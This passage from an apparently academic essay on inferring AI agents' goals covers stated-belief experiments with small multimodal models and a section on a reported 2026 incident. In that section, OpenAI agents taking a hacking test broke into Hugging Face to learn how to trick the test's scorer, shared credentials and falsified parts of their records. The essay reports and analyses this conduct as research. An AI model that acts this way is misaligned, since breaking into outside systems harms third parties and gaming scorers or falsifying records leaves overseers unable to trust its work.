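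That experiment is weak evidence. The networks sorted points into two groups and did not pursue a goal over time. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe them as linear, and multiplying together the weights of a linear network's layers gives the single rule it uses to separate the groups. So the task could be recoverable from the weights even if a classifier given the raw weights fails to find it. Bush and colleagues, in contrast, read the activations of one network as it ran, and their method did not require two networks to store their plans in the same way.

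Rajcic and Søgaard's evidence from biology is more of a challenge to realists. They cite a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues in which brain cells in mice tracked the animal's progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal. A researcher who searched only for a representation of the goal, such as cheese, would have missed what was guiding the mouse. The Sokoban player may be similar, since probes found routes in it but nobody showed that it represents a solved puzzle.

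A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the agent. An astronaut heading for the Evening Star is heading for Venus, whether or not she knows they are the same, and what is in her head isn't enough to make that true. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing agents in realistic simulations with other agents to see when persistent behaviour arises, before labelling it with a goal. They want researchers to state the assumptions behind the existing measures, which they don't reject.

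One answer is that the measures are relative but that this is not a problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, argues that formal measures make the interpretation explicit, because they score an agent against stated candidate goals. A train's speed is also relative, but once we fix what it is measured against, the speed is a matter of fact. Similarly, how much "it wants parcels" improves predictions over chance is a fact about the robot and its building. The comparison fails for the choice of goals, because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame of reference to another, but no rule converts a score for delivering into a score for a goal that nobody listed.

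Arghal and colleagues are less optimistic that behaviour alone can reveal an agent's goal. They think experiments could identify the goal under conditions such as perfect rationality and perfect generalisation, but that these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

### Stated beliefs of language models

A language model can write down its beliefs before it acts, which provides another kind of evidence. A stated belief is text that the model produces, not a learned expectation or an observer's estimate, and it may or may not be related to the choice that follows.

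Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, measured how often the two agree in three small models that process both images and text. In one task, the model looks for an object hidden under one of four cups, which it can lift one at a time. If it has found a different object under cup 1 and nothing under cup 3, the object it is looking for is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. Before each action, the model writes a line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". It then lifts another cup or gives a final answer. Its instructions are to answer only when the evidence identifies the answer.

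The untrained models often gave a final answer when the evidence was insufficient and their own line still named several answers. Sin and colleagues found that they did so on between 3% and 68% of such turns, across the three models and three sets of tasks. In a set of puzzles where the model sees a large picture through a small moving window, 57 to 91% of all answers came with a line that still listed several possibilities. Yet the lines in those puzzles were exactly right on about 76 to 82% of turns, so the models frequently wrote down a correct belief and then did not act on it.

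This could mean that the line had little influence on the choice, or that the model used the belief but had a stronger tendency to finish quickly than to follow the instruction. In either case, an observer who took the line at face value and assumed the model wanted to answer correctly would have predicted the wrong action.

Sin and colleagues then trained the models with a reward computed by the simulator, which tracks exactly which answers are still consistent with the evidence. The reward heavily penalised answering too soon and did not depend on what the belief line contained. After training, the models answered on only 0.1 to 2.2% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their belief line named several answers. The belief lines did not become consistently more accurate, but the models' actions matched them more closely.

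When the line named a single answer and the model went on to give a final answer, the two matched at least 96% of the time, both before and after training. Mistakes in the line also carried over to the final answer. On the tabletop tasks, when a trained model answered wrongly despite having enough evidence, its line had already ruled out the true answer in 85 to 97% of cases.

None of this settles whether the line causes the action, because the model reasons privately before writing either, and that reasoning could produce both. Something besides the line may also affect the action. In the games used for training, when one trained model's line named a single answer, the model answered on 66% of turns if the evidence agreed, but on only 32% if the evidence still allowed several answers. However, this difference disappears on the tabletop tasks, pooled over all three models (78.6% and 78.5%),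 so it may only reflect the mix of games. A better test, suggested by the Sokoban experiment, would be to replace "cups 2, 4" with "cup 4" just before the model acts and see whether it stops searching.

Rewarding the line itself can also lead a model to act on its stated belief almost always, whether or not the evidence supports that belief. When Sin and colleagues added such a reward for one model, the model answered on 98% of single-answer lines that the evidence supported and on 95% of those that it didn't.

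### A motive inferred from transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had to work out why from the records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judges in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

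The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary of the same title that learning how to trick the scorer was the most common reason agents gave for joining. Others said they wanted solutions to their particular tasks, or shared credentials and infrastructure. This summary describes the same investigation, so it isn't independent support.

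The agents' beliefs about their situation also fit the inferred motive. They had already worked out how to generate the codes that were supposed to prove success, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained the wrong way. An agent with those beliefs would have little use for a stolen solution but could benefit greatly from knowing how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, the agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Without the written record, an observer would have struggled to explain why the agents went to such lengths to get round a check that was not running.

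METR acknowledges that the inference is uncertain. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The same model also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. Some records were incomplete, and agents had falsified small parts of others. "Mainly" also summarises the reasons of hundreds of agents, which may not all have had the same one.

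A realist would add that a reason given in a transcript may not be why the agent acted, as Sin and colleagues' untrained models show on a much smaller scale. To help find out, researchers could use Ward and colleagues' test. They would put the agents in a sealed copy of the situation, give them a full description of the scorer and see whether they still attacked. The investigators could not have run this test on the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
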